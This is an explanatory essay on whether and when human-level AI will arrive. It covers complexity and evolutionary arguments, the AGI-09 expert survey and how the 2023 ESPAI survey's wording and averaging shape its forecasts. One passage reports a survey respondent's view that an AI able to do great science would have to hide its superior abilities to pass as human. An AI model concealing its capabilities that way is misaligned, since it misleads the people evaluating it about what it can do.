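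Protein folding is a good example from science. The technologist Ramez Naam, who argued that AI would not improve itself at runaway speed, observed that some important versions of the folding problem are exponentially difficult. Yet in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. It had learned from natural proteins, which must fold reliably to be useful to a cell.

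The limits of complexity theory apply to brains too. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that robots would only need better heuristics than the ones evolution gave us to outdo us, and would not have to solve NP-hard problems in general.

Some problems, however, are hard in the typical case and not just the worst one. Modern encryption depends on such problems, because a code would be useless if attackers could break most messages. If finding a human-level program were like breaking a good code, approximations and shortcuts would not help much. Nobody has shown that it is, and the steady gains from training larger networks suggest that it isn't. Someone trying to guess a good encryption key makes no such gradual progress, because a nearly correct guess reveals nothing about the right one.

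### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects that around 2045 machines will bring about a "Singularity", a period of change too fast to foresee. Kurzweil based his case on exponential trends, especially in computing power. Allen and Greaves replied that faster hardware is not enough, because someone also has to write the software.

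AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of neuroscience, and there is no sign of one. Breakthroughs such as the discovery that the brain can rewire itself arrive irregularly. Each advance also reveals further complications, so the next level of understanding is harder to reach than the last. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake.

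They thought it would hold back the other two routes as well. A brain scan is useless without knowledge of how the parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their point that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how everything works together. They also saw AI research as far from building a mind from scratch and not speeding up.

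In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title the article parodied, and had cited only an essay from 2001. Allen and Greaves had suggested that evolution shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. Kurzweil answered that the plan for the brain has to fit inside the genome, which is about 800 million bytes long and very repetitive. Kurzweil estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of them for the brain. That is smaller than many computer programs, so Kurzweil argued that the brain must consist largely of a few patterns repeated many times, with learning supplying the rest.

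This is a good answer to the claim that every circuit is special, but it is weaker evidence that anyone will find the plan soon. The estimate leaves out the cell machinery that the genome needs to work. Even a short program can also be very hard to find, as Perfect-vs-Chance illustrates, and there are 2 to the power of 200 million different files of 25 million bytes.

AI Impacts judged that Allen and Greaves had not given enough evidence to settle the matter. Even if progress is slow and there is far to go, nobody can work out whether researchers will get there by a particular year without measuring both the speed and the distance. This criticism seems fair, and it also applies to Kurzweil's optimism about brain science.

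The argument was most clearly wrong about how much building AI depends on understanding the brain. Neuroscientists still have no full theory of the brain, so the brake may be real, but the developers of today's leading systems avoided it by training networks that they only partly understand. Allen and Greaves could still be right about 2045 if the missing abilities require the scientific understanding that developers have so far done without.

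### What evolution shows, and who is around to see it

Some people argue that engineers with foresight should be able to match what evolution did blindly. In a quantitative version of this argument, researchers could, if all else fails, run evolution again on a computer. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined both versions in "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" (2012).

Running evolution again would take a very large amount of computing power. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, reports the conclusion that computers would need more than a century of Moore's law (the trend by which computing power doubles about every two years) to match the computing power of the whole evolution of intelligence. In a simplified version of the calculation, the animals alive at any one time have 10²⁵ neurons between them, and simulating each neuron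 takes 1,000 operations a second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would then take 10³⁷ operations a second. The fastest computer of 2012 did fewer than 10¹⁷, and closing that gap would take nearly 140 years at one doubling every two years.

Engineers could skip much of this. They could select for intelligence directly, while evolution mostly selected for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. They also would not have to wait years for each generation to grow up. The sum therefore looks like a generous upper limit on how hard the search could be.

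But it is an upper limit only if evolution on Earth was typical, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that our existence might be no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion. In a big enough universe it still evolves somewhere, and those creatures find that evolution succeeded on their planet, just as they would if it succeeded on every second planet. This is called an observation selection effect. If we are the one success in a trillion, a computer that repeated Earth's history once would almost certainly fail to produce intelligent life, and we should expect the search to take a trillion times as much computing.

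How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Some philosophers hold that you should think of yourself as a random pick from all the observers who actually exist. On that view, we would expect to see what we see whether intelligence is rare or common, so we learn almost nothing from our existence about how easily intelligence evolves. Others hold that you should favor theories on which more observers exist, because you would then be more likely to exist. Universes in which intelligence evolves easily contain far more observers, so on this view our existence is strong evidence that it evolves easily, and the selection effect doesn't weaken the argument. But this view also has odd consequences, such as making anyone who accepts it nearly certain that the universe is enormous before seeing any astronomical evidence.

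Some of the evidence does not depend on this dispute. Octopuses and crows solve puzzles, and our last common ancestor with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Our existence depended on our own ancestors becoming clever, but not on octopuses doing so. Octopus intelligence is therefore nearly unbiased evidence that evolution can get from simple nerves to a fairly capable brain without extraordinary luck.

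Evidence from other lineages extends only to about the level of a clever animal, since none of them has produced science. For the change from clever animal to human, the only evidence is timing. An extremely improbable step would usually take hundreds of millions of years, a good part of the time available, even on the planets where it succeeds. Our ancestors went from something like an ape to modern humans in about six million years, so that change is unlikely to have included such a step. The origin of life may have been extremely improbable, but AI developers do not have to repeat it.

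Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without defeating it, by an amount that depends on the disputed theory. Since then, developers have found a route that needs less computation than those considered in either version of the argument. The largest training runs of 2025 used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations in total, while the simulated evolution above would use more than 10⁴⁴. Much of the saving comes from training on text, which lets a network learn from what evolved brains have produced instead of repeating their evolution.

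### Is an essential idea missing?

Many AI researchers think that AGI is feasible but that today's methods will not get there. The best-known evidence is a survey for a report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025 by a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened. The survey drew 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

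The question asked only about scaling up, which means using more data, more computing power and larger models. Journalists sometimes reported the result as a finding that most experts doubt AGI, but someone who expects one new idea to produce AGI in ten years would also have answered "unlikely". The answers are compatible with almost any date and do not suggest that AGI is impossible. The respondents were also volunteers. Academics, who rarely get to train the largest models, may be more inclined than industry researchers to think that new ideas matter more than size. Even so, 76% is a large majority, and anyone who forecasts AGI by simply extending the growth of computing power has to explain why most of these specialists were wrong.

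In *The AI Race*, presented at the AAAI's conference, Sublime (2025) made the stronger argument that deep neural networks, the basis of nearly all current AI, are poor candidates for AGI because of their many limitations. Sublime discusses three families of modern systems and concludes that the real danger comes from the flaws, uses and lack of regulation of existing AI.

Progress since then has been fast. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in skilled-human time, that a model can complete with 80% success. The best model of March 2025 managed about 15 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the figure was 1.5 hours in April 2026 and reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, with a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This does not quite refute the 76%, because besides scaling up, developers had models practice at length on problems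 with checkable answers and learn to reason through many steps before replying. It is unclear whether that was a new idea or part of "current approaches", since the survey did not define the phrase, and a respondent can always say that whatever worked was new. The progress does count against the expectation that AI would stall until a completely different kind of breakthrough.

### Data, power and learning on the job

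The practical constraints that people argued about in 2025 and 2026 are less dramatic than a theorem, and easier to measure.

AI developers may run out of human writing to train models on. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text (a token is a word or part of one), and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Van Rooij and colleagues cite the shortage of good training data as a sign that their theorem is holding true in practice. Developers have responded by having models generate their own training data. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder for work like diplomacy or nursery teaching, where people can't easily tell a good attempt from a bad one, so a data shortage could leave AI strong in some fields and weak in others for a long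 time.

Another Epoch AI study from 2024 examined how electricity, chips, data and the delays inside very large computers limit the growth of AI training. Power supply and chip manufacturing were the tightest limits, but the study concluded that by 2030 a company could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, around 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for its 2023 model GPT-4. If AGI needs much more computing than that, it will have to wait for more power stations and chip factories, or for more efficient methods. Such limits could delay AGI, but they give little reason to think it can't be built.

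Of the possible obstacles to human-level AI, the inability to learn on the job looks most like one that needs a new idea to solve. A new employee is often not much use in the first month but gets better through practice and correction. A standard language model does not change after training. It can keep notes or reread earlier conversations, but what it picks up from one client does not become a lasting skill. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this limitation, more than any lack of raw intelligence, was why companies had not replaced more of their office workers with AI. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. He still thought the problem was solvable, and guessed that by about 2032 an AI would learn on the job as well as a person does. Someone more optimistic could argue that good enough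 notes, read by a clever enough model, would be nearly as useful as learning on the job.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel of experts which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The published highlights don't list those factors, but they include the experts' forecast dates, which show roughly how much the obstacles matter. Assuming AGI comes before 2100, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI will come before 2100, so the overall chances are about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The remaining 20% covers everything that could prevent AGI this century, including a ban, a catastrophe, a panel that cannot agree, and the possibility that AGI is too hard to build.

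## What did researchers at the AGI-09 conference expect?

An early attempt to question specialists in detail about AGI took place in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference in Washington, DC, for people trying to build it. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, worked with the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and Ben's father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel, to survey 21 of the participants. Most of the 21 expected human-level AI within a few decades, but nine apparently thought that superhuman AI would never arrive.

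### A method from climate science

The survey was an expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probability estimates from a small number of specialists. Baum and colleagues adapted it from earlier elicitations, mainly one published in 2006 by Granger Morgan, Peter Adams and David Keith. Morgan's team had asked 24 climate and atmospheric scientists how strongly aerosols, the tiny particles that pollution adds to the air, affect the Earth's energy balance. Such a study is meant to record the range of informed opinion and the reasons behind it, rather than how many people in a profession hold each view, so two dozen participants can be enough.

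The climate scientists could base their estimates on measurements and physical models, but nobody in 2009 had a comparable theory of what it takes to build an AGI. Careful questioning could show how unsure the AGI-09 respondents were, but it couldn't make their estimates better informed.

Goertzel and his two colleagues summarized their results in the transhumanist magazine *h+* in February 2010, before the journal paper came out. According to that article, eleven of the 21 respondents were academics: six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Three led research at independent AI organizations, three did so at information technology organizations, and two worked for major corporations. The other two were an administrator at a nonprofit and a software patent attorney. All but four of the respondents were doing AI research at the time.

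Respondents gave a best guess at the date of each of four milestones: a Turing test, third-grade schoolwork, Nobel-quality science and superhuman intelligence. They also gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of reaching each one. These extra dates can show disagreement that a single date would miss. Two people might both name 2040, for example, while one is 90% sure of the milestone by 2050 and the other only by 2200. AI Impacts treats the best guesses as the years by which respondents saw a 50% chance, but the extra dates revealed that Participant 17 seemed to mean something else by "best guess".

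Baum and the Goertzels then emailed the participants individually written follow-up questions. According to Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 18 of the 21 answered. The survey is unusual mostly for the explanations that respondents gave.

### The dates, and the people who answered "never"

The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 10% date is 20 years before the 50% date and the 90% date is 35 years after it, so the typical respondent allowed more room for a late arrival than for an early one.

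Individual answers varied widely. In a blog post about the magazine article, Nader Elhefnawy (2010) counted the best guesses in its chart. Fifteen of the 21 respondents expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, and 11 expected superhuman AI by then. Nine answered "never" for superhuman AI, the most agreement Elhefnawy found on any point. Another blogger also counted nine (*when will the computers get radically brilliant?*, 2010). destinyland's summary for the technology site Slashdot, *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, reported that seven expected AI to do Nobel-quality work within 20 years and five expected superhuman intelligence as well.

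If these counts are right, at least three of the 21 respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s but thought that nobody would ever build superhuman AI. Nobody expected superhuman AI to come before the other milestones, so the 11 who expected it by the 2040s must be among the 15 who expected a machine to pass the Turing test by then. That leaves four who expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s but didn't expect superhuman AI by then. Of the 10 respondents who didn't expect superhuman AI by the 2040s, all but one answered "never", so at least three of these four must have done so.

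In Chalmers's terms, that is close to accepting the premise that AI is coming but rejecting the premise that AI+ will follow. It isn't the same, because a machine could pass a Turing test without being as intelligent as an average human in other ways. The published highlights don't include reasons for the "never" answers. These respondents may have thought superhuman AI was impossible, or only that nobody would manage to build it.

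Goertzel and colleagues wrote that most of the experts were optimistic and that "a few were more pessimistic about the timing". That is a fair description of the answers about the Turing test, but not of those about superhuman AI, which nine of the 21 experts ruled out. They also reported that even the most pessimistic respondents gave at least a 10% chance of reaching some milestone within a few decades, but that milestone could be as modest as third-grade schoolwork.

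### Nobel-quality science before small talk?

The respondents disagreed about the order of three of the four milestones. They agreed only that the fourth, superhuman AI, would come last or at the same time as another milestone. This is nearly true by definition, since a machine that surpasses people in general should be able to do what a schoolchild does.

Several respondents expected machines to do Nobel-quality science before they could pass a Turing test, even though children learn to chat long before they can do research. One argued that a machine capable of great science would have to hide its superior abilities to pass as human. Another thought that both milestones took the same kinds of intelligence, but that a machine taking the Turing test would also have to fake human irrationality, imperfection and emotion. A third thought that passing a third-grade exam might come first, because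 better language processing could get a program through it "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

Some of this variety came from a vague question about the Turing test, though Goertzel and colleagues thought the variety reflected a rich understanding of intelligence. In an April 2010 blog post, one respondent explained that they had rated the test so hard because they had always assumed the judges would know enough about psychiatry, the brain and AI to catch an inferior machine fairly quickly. Baum and the Goertzels seem to have had an ordinary social conversation in mind, though they steered people who asked toward an hour-long version. Two respondents who agree completely about the future of AI can give dates decades apart if one pictures a panel of experts and the other pictures a chat with a stranger.

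The same respondent read the chart as showing that 42% of the group expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years, and 38% expected third-grade ability in that time. Although the difference is only one person out of 21, the respondent suspected that too many colleagues were thinking of ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that persuaded some people they were reading the words of a human doctor.

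This disagreement makes it hard to use the survey as a forecast of "human-level AI". AI Impacts uses the Turing-test dates as that forecast when it compares AGI-09 with other surveys. Those dates are too late for respondents who thought Nobel-quality science was easier than passing as human, and too early for those who thought a clever chatbot could pass.

### Money, methods and danger

Baum and the Goertzels also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. The forecasts moved by only a few years. But some participants read $1 billion instead because of a typing error, so the result may understate the effect people expected $100 billion to have.

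Their comments suggest that the skepticism was real, though. Several thought that a large increase in funding would slow the field down by turning scholars into fundraisers and administrators. One expected it to bring corruption and make life harder for dissenters. Others pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded government program of the 1980s that followed a single approach and failed. Many believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people.

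Goertzel and colleagues argued that these views were probably sincere, because the respondents were the people who would gain most from extra funding. This argument is only partly convincing, because several respondents recommended modest grants to many groups with different approaches, which is also the arrangement most likely to fund the people at a small AGI conference. The respondent with the blog thought that the right team could build AGI in ten years for well under $500 million, but that governments could not tell which team that was. The respondent therefore wanted them to spend $2 billion to $4 billion on many teams and gradually shift the money to the most successful. Someone with that view can think that funding matters a great deal and still expect little from $100 billion a year. In the published comments, respondents also treat money as a way to pay researchers. They don't mention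 computing power, which has since become the main expense of the leading AI companies.

Many researchers at AGI-09, like most of the AAAI's respondents in 2025, thought existing methods would not be enough. Most of the group still expected human-level AI within decades, so they evidently thought someone would find the missing theory.

Respondents could choose from a list of methods that included neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, and an "integrative" design that combined several techniques. A strong majority favored the integrative design. Probability theory did best among the specific techniques, though only a few people backed it strongly. A few others were convinced that robots were the way to AGI. Ben Goertzel's own project, OpenCog, was an integrative design, and the conference attracted others who worked the same way, so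 this result may partly reflect who attended. Developers have since made the most progress with large neural networks.

In the last set of questions, respondents estimated the chance of an outcome bad for humanity if the first AGI to pass a Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company. Four people put it above 60% in every case. Only four gave the same figure for all three developers, so most thought the danger depended on who built the AGI. Some worried more about the AGI itself and others about people misusing it. One respondent predicted that within thirty years computers would probably do virtually all trained intellectual work "for pennies an hour" and eliminate most well-paid jobs.

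### Two earlier polls and a later one

Goertzel and colleagues compared their results with two earlier polls. The first was taken at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked fifty years since the workshop there that launched the field. In that poll, 41% chose "more than 50 years", 41% chose "never", and the remaining 18% presumably expected success within 50 years.

Goertzel and colleagues describe the AI@50 respondents as handpicked academic AI researchers who mostly did not work on AGI. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) is more cautious, since nobody seems to know how many people answered, and Muehlhauser suggests that many were students. Muehlhauser also thinks that some may have taken the question to be partly about machine consciousness, because it asked when computers would "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence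 Conference* (Moor, 2006) quotes similar wording from the proposal for the original workshop, in which the organizers conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Read literally, the survey question sets a very demanding standard, which a machine that did all our science but had no sense of humor might not meet.

The second was a 2007 online poll by the futurist Bruce Klein, who asked when AI would surpass human-level intelligence and received 888 answers. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* reports that they came from unspecified "friends" and that roughly half gave a date before 2050. According to a footnote in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Klein worked at the time for the Singularity Institute and for Novamente, Ben Goertzel's AI company. The poll is therefore not very independent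 of the AGI-09 survey.

Goertzel and the writer James Barrat surveyed the AGI conference again in 2011. *AGI-11 survey* (Mills 2018) reports that 60 of more than 200 registered participants answered two multiple-choice questions by email. Nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030, and nearly 90% before 2100.

| Poll | Who answered | What they dated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Unknown number of conference participants | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 41% more than 50 years, 41% never |
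| Klein, 2007 | 888 people online | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | About half before 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 conference participants | Passing a Turing test | Median 50% date of 2040 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | The same 21 | Superhuman AI | 11 by the 2040s, 9 never |
| AGI-11, 2011 | 60 conference participants | AGI, "however I define it" | Nearly half before 2030 |

Goertzel and colleagues concluded that their survey broadly agreed with the two earlier polls. They wrote that all three suggested that significant numbers of informed people thought AGI likely around the middle of the century or sooner. The blog *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* called this conclusion "simply without merit", because 82% of the AI@50 respondents thought the goal impossible or more than 50 years away.

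The blogger is mostly right. At most 18% of the AI@50 respondents expected success by 2056, while about half of Klein's respondents expected it by 2050 and about 70% of those at AGI-09 expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s. However, "more than 50 years" could mean 2060, which is close to mid-century, and the AI@50 question set a higher bar than the others. The polls are worded so differently that nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to differences between the respondents rather than the questions.

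### What 21 people can show

The participants were likely to be optimistic about AGI, since they had chosen to attend a conference about building it, and people rarely devote their careers to something they think will never work. Ben Goertzel, who built AGI systems and helped run the conference, was as optimistic as anyone. In a collection of predictions from the World Economic Forum (2018), he joked that human-level AI would arrive on December 8, 2026, his sixtieth birthday.

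Later evidence suggests that this kind of selection affects the dates people give. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at two large mainstream AI conferences and at a joint meeting that included that year's AGI conference. Those at the joint meeting gave earlier dates and were less uncertain about them. However, AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) points out that AGI researchers work on the problem most closely related to human-level AI, so they may know the most about it, even though they are also the most likely to be too optimistic.

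The group was also very small. The median of 21 answers is the eleventh, and eleven people expected superhuman AI by the 2040s, so the median is the latest of their answers. If two of them had answered "never" instead, the median would have been "never".

Even a random sample of 21 would have left the median very uncertain. The true median of all AGI researchers would be earlier than the sixth-earliest answer only if five or fewer of the 21 came from the half of the profession that expected earlier dates. The chance of that is about 1.3%, the same as getting five or fewer heads in 21 coin tosses. The same applies at the other end, so there would be a 97% chance that the true median lay between the sixth answer and the sixteenth. That range extends to some time after the 2040s for the Turing test and to "never" for superhuman AI.

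A larger sample would have fixed this problem but not the selection bias. If Klein's 888 respondents had been a random sample, the proportion expecting superhuman AI before 2050 would be accurate to within about three percentage points. But they were friends of Klein, an AGI enthusiast, so the proportion is accurate only for that group.

Detailed answers are better for finding out what people mean. Those from AGI-09 showed that some respondents thought Nobel-quality science was easier than conversation, that people had different Turing tests in mind, and that one had misunderstood "best guess". The shorter AGI-11 questionnaire let each respondent define AGI in their own way, so two people who both chose "before 2030" might have been predicting different machines. About 85% also agreed that AGI would be good for humankind, but they could only answer "true" or "false". Someone who saw a 30%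 chance of disaster might well have answered "true", whereas at AGI-09 they would have written 30%. Several AGI-11 respondents complained about the lack of options.

A survey of 21 volunteers cannot show how common an opinion is, especially at a conference on AGI, where one would expect to find people with fringe beliefs about it. Goertzel and colleagues may have been right that belief in AGI "just around the corner" was no longer fringe, but the survey doesn't establish this. In the journal paper, Baum and colleagues concluded more modestly that the possibility of human-level AI in the near term deserves serious consideration. The survey supports this better, because a possibility can deserve attention even if few people believe in it.

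Ben Goertzel used the survey in a different argument in 2011, in an essay with Loosemore on the intelligence explosion. They assumed that someone could build an AGI that understood its own design, and referred readers to the AGI-09 survey for opinions on whether this was possible. They called its sample "admittedly biased" and reported that a majority thought such an AGI achievable by the middle of the century, while many others expected it much later.

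This was a reasonable way to keep their essay short, but the survey only weakly supports the assumption they needed. Baum and the Goertzels had not asked about a machine that could understand and improve its own design. The closest milestones they asked about were Nobel-quality science and superhuman intelligence, and "much later" understates the view of the nine people who answered "never" for superhuman AI. A vote also can't settle whether such a machine is possible. If Penrose were right about the physics of the brain, AGI researchers who had never accepted his argument would still predict human-level computers. Their optimism shows that people who worked on the problem every day knew of no obstacle they considered fatal, but anyone who had found one would probably have stopped going to the conference.

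## How is a timeline survey run, and how much does the wording decide the answer?

Baum and the Goertzels questioned 21 people at length. For the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts and its partners asked thousands of researchers short, standard questions, and the best-known result is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. That year depends partly on how the surveyors worded the questions and combined the answers, and other reasonable choices give years from 2040 to 2116.

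### From 20,066 addresses to 2,778 responses

To survey AI researchers, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 in any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Choosing people by a fixed rule stops surveyors from inviting only the experts they expect to agree with.

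The team took most of its questions from the 2016 survey so that it could compare answers over time. It tested new questions by having AI researchers and students take the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant. A similar test at AGI-09 might have revealed that people had different Turing tests in mind.

The team also tested whether paying people would raise the response rate. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they put the addresses in random order and offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone the money for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. People with strong views on the future of AI may answer such a survey for nothing, and $50 gives everyone else a reason to take part.

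The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, which made it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their opinions. But the emails also linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could still have learned more about the topic.

The survey ran for two weeks in October 2023, with at least four reminders. Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 did not work. Of the other 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question, and 95% of those reached the end. The people who answered may think differently from those who didn't.

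Each respondent saw only part of the survey. Everyone got four of the 39 questions about particular tasks, and only some people got the question about HLMI. The published forecasts therefore come from 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace says that the average question got an answer from 96% of the people who saw it. She is replying to some critics who concluded from the smaller answer counts that most respondents skipped the questions.

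The software chose at random who got which question, so the survey also works as an experiment. Two large random groups should hold nearly the same views on average. If they read different forms of a question and their answers differ by decades, the wording is almost certainly responsible.

### Three points and a curve

Half of the respondents got the fixed-probabilities framing, in which they said in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half got the fixed-years framing, in which they gave the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For the other milestones, the last period was 50 years. The 40 was a slip in an earlier survey, and the team kept it for consistency.) Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.

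Grace and colleagues removed or corrected some of the answers. A 40% chance of HLMI within 10 years and a 30% chance within 20 must be a mistake, because the longer period includes the shorter one. They removed 555 answers with this mistake. They removed another 117 in which the three probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had made the first mistake elsewhere. Someone who writes 20%, 30% and 50% may be giving a valid forecast, but may also be dividing 100% among three periods. When someone typed a calendar year instead of a number of years, the team converted it, so 2033 became 10. Including incomplete and non-numerical answers, the team discarded less than 8% of the 17,793 answers about milestones.

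The gamma curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to these points have two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for the timescale. For each person they chose the curve F that made this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p₁ is the probability the person gave for year t₁, F(t₁) is the curve's probability for the same year, and so on. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually misses a third. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzed the answers and found that some of the misses are bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which cuts the chance that the milestone takes longer from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. In the sum above, this counts as a small error, no worse than fitting 60% to an answer of 50%. Adamczewski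 prefers flexible curves that pass through all three points, but found that switching to them hardly changed the overall forecast.

The last step, averaging the curves, has a much larger effect on the result.

### Averaging three imaginary forecasts

Suppose that only three people had answered. Ana sees a 50% chance of HLMI within 5 years, Omar within 20, and Ruth within 100. Each person's curve is

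F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m),

where t is the number of years from now and m is the person's 50% date. This is one of the simplest curves in the gamma family. It means that the chance of HLMI *not* having arrived halves every m years, so Omar gives HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, 75% within 40 and 87.5% within 60.

| Years from now | Ana | Omar | Ruth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 16% | 3% | 23% |
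| 18 | 92% | 46% | 12% | 50% |
| 40 | 99.6% | 75% | 24% | 66% |
| 175 | 100% | 99.8% | 70% | 90% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% at about 18 years and 90% at about 175, a forecast that none of the three people holds. The early part depends mostly on Ana, whose forecast brings the average to 10% in less than two years. Her curve reaches 90% after 17 years and Omar's after 66, so the later rise depends mostly on Ruth. In a real survey, too, the optimists largely determine the 10% date and the pessimists the 90% date. A wide gap between those dates may mean that each person is very unsure, or that people are each fairly sure but disagree.

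Averaging the three 50% dates (5, 20 and 100 years) would give about 42 years, more than twice the 18 years from the averaged curve. If Ruth changed her answer from 100 years to 1,000, the mean of the dates would rise to 342 years, while the 50% point on the averaged curve would move only from 18 years to about 22.

This problem is severe in the real data. Among respondents who named years, the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but Adamczewski calculates that the mean was about 457,000 years, because Grace and colleagues had entered 100,000,000 years for the few people who answered "never".

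If Ruth says "never", her probability is zero in every year. The averaged curve then reaches 50% at about 23 years and never passes 67%, because only two of the three people think HLMI will ever arrive. If 100,000,000 years is entered for Ruth instead, the curve eventually passes 67%, but only millions of years from now. The 50% date stays at about 23 years, which fits Grace and colleagues' report that the exact number made no difference to their analysis.

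The 50% year can therefore be misleading about whether researchers think HLMI is too hard to build. When Ruth goes from expecting HLMI in about a century to thinking it impossible, that year moves by only about five years. Almost a third of researchers could think HLMI impossible while the published forecast still gave it a 50% chance within a generation.

Adamczewski takes the median, or middle, probability for each year instead of the mean. In the example this is always Omar's, so the combined forecast is 10% at 3 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 66. This curve starts later than the averaged one and finishes much earlier, and Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers, but it also discards information, since Ruth could say 100 years or "never" without changing it. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement.

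Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to confident answers. If one person gives a 50% chance and another 1%, the ordinary average is 25.5% and the geometric method gives about 9%. If the second person says 0.01% instead, the ordinary average barely changes, but the geometric method gives about 1%. This makes sense if the second person has grounds for such confidence. Adamczewski could not apply the method directly to the ESPAI because in nearly every year some of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and one such curve pulls the whole result to the same extreme.

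Combining forecasts into one curve hides how much people disagree, whichever method is used. For FAOL by 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of curves near 0% and another near 100%. An average close to 50% therefore reflects a split between these groups, and few people think the chances are even. The narrow band around the averaged curve in the published graphs shows only the statistical uncertainty in the average, which is small because the sample was large.

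### Naming a year or naming a probability

People with settled forecasts would give the same forecast whether a survey asked them for years or probabilities. Someone who sees a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years should answer "20 years" if one version asks when the chance will reach 50%, and "50%" if the other asks how likely HLMI is within 20 years.

In 2023, the averaged curve for respondents asked to name years reached 50% after 17 years, while the curve for those asked to name probabilities reached it after 34. The raw answers, before any curve fitting, also differed. When asked how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 50%, respondents gave a median answer of 20. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, they gave a median answer of 30%, and the median reached 50% only for the 40-year period.

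The same thing happened with other milestones. For the automation of retail sales jobs, the median respondent who named probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2043. Among those who named years, 85% gave a 50% date of 2043 or earlier. Naming probabilities also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the effect is not limited to one sample.

Grace and colleagues report the effect without explaining it. The cause may be that the question "How many years until a 90% chance?" implies that HLMI will become 90% likely at some point. A skeptic has to type "never" to reject that assumption, whereas a skeptic asked for probabilities can write 5%. If so, the people who named years gave dates that were too early, and 34 years is closer to what researchers believe.

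The periods of 10, 20 and 40 years may also suggest to respondents that sensible people expect a long wait. Someone who had been thinking of five years might then lower their probabilities, in which case 17 years would be closer to what respondents believed. Or perhaps most respondents had no forecast until they read the question and made one up from whatever it suggested, in which case neither number measures a belief they held before the survey. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive.

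The published estimate of 2047 averages all of these curves, so it falls between the two results. It would have been about 2040 if Grace and colleagues had asked everyone to name years, and about 2057 if they had asked everyone for probabilities.

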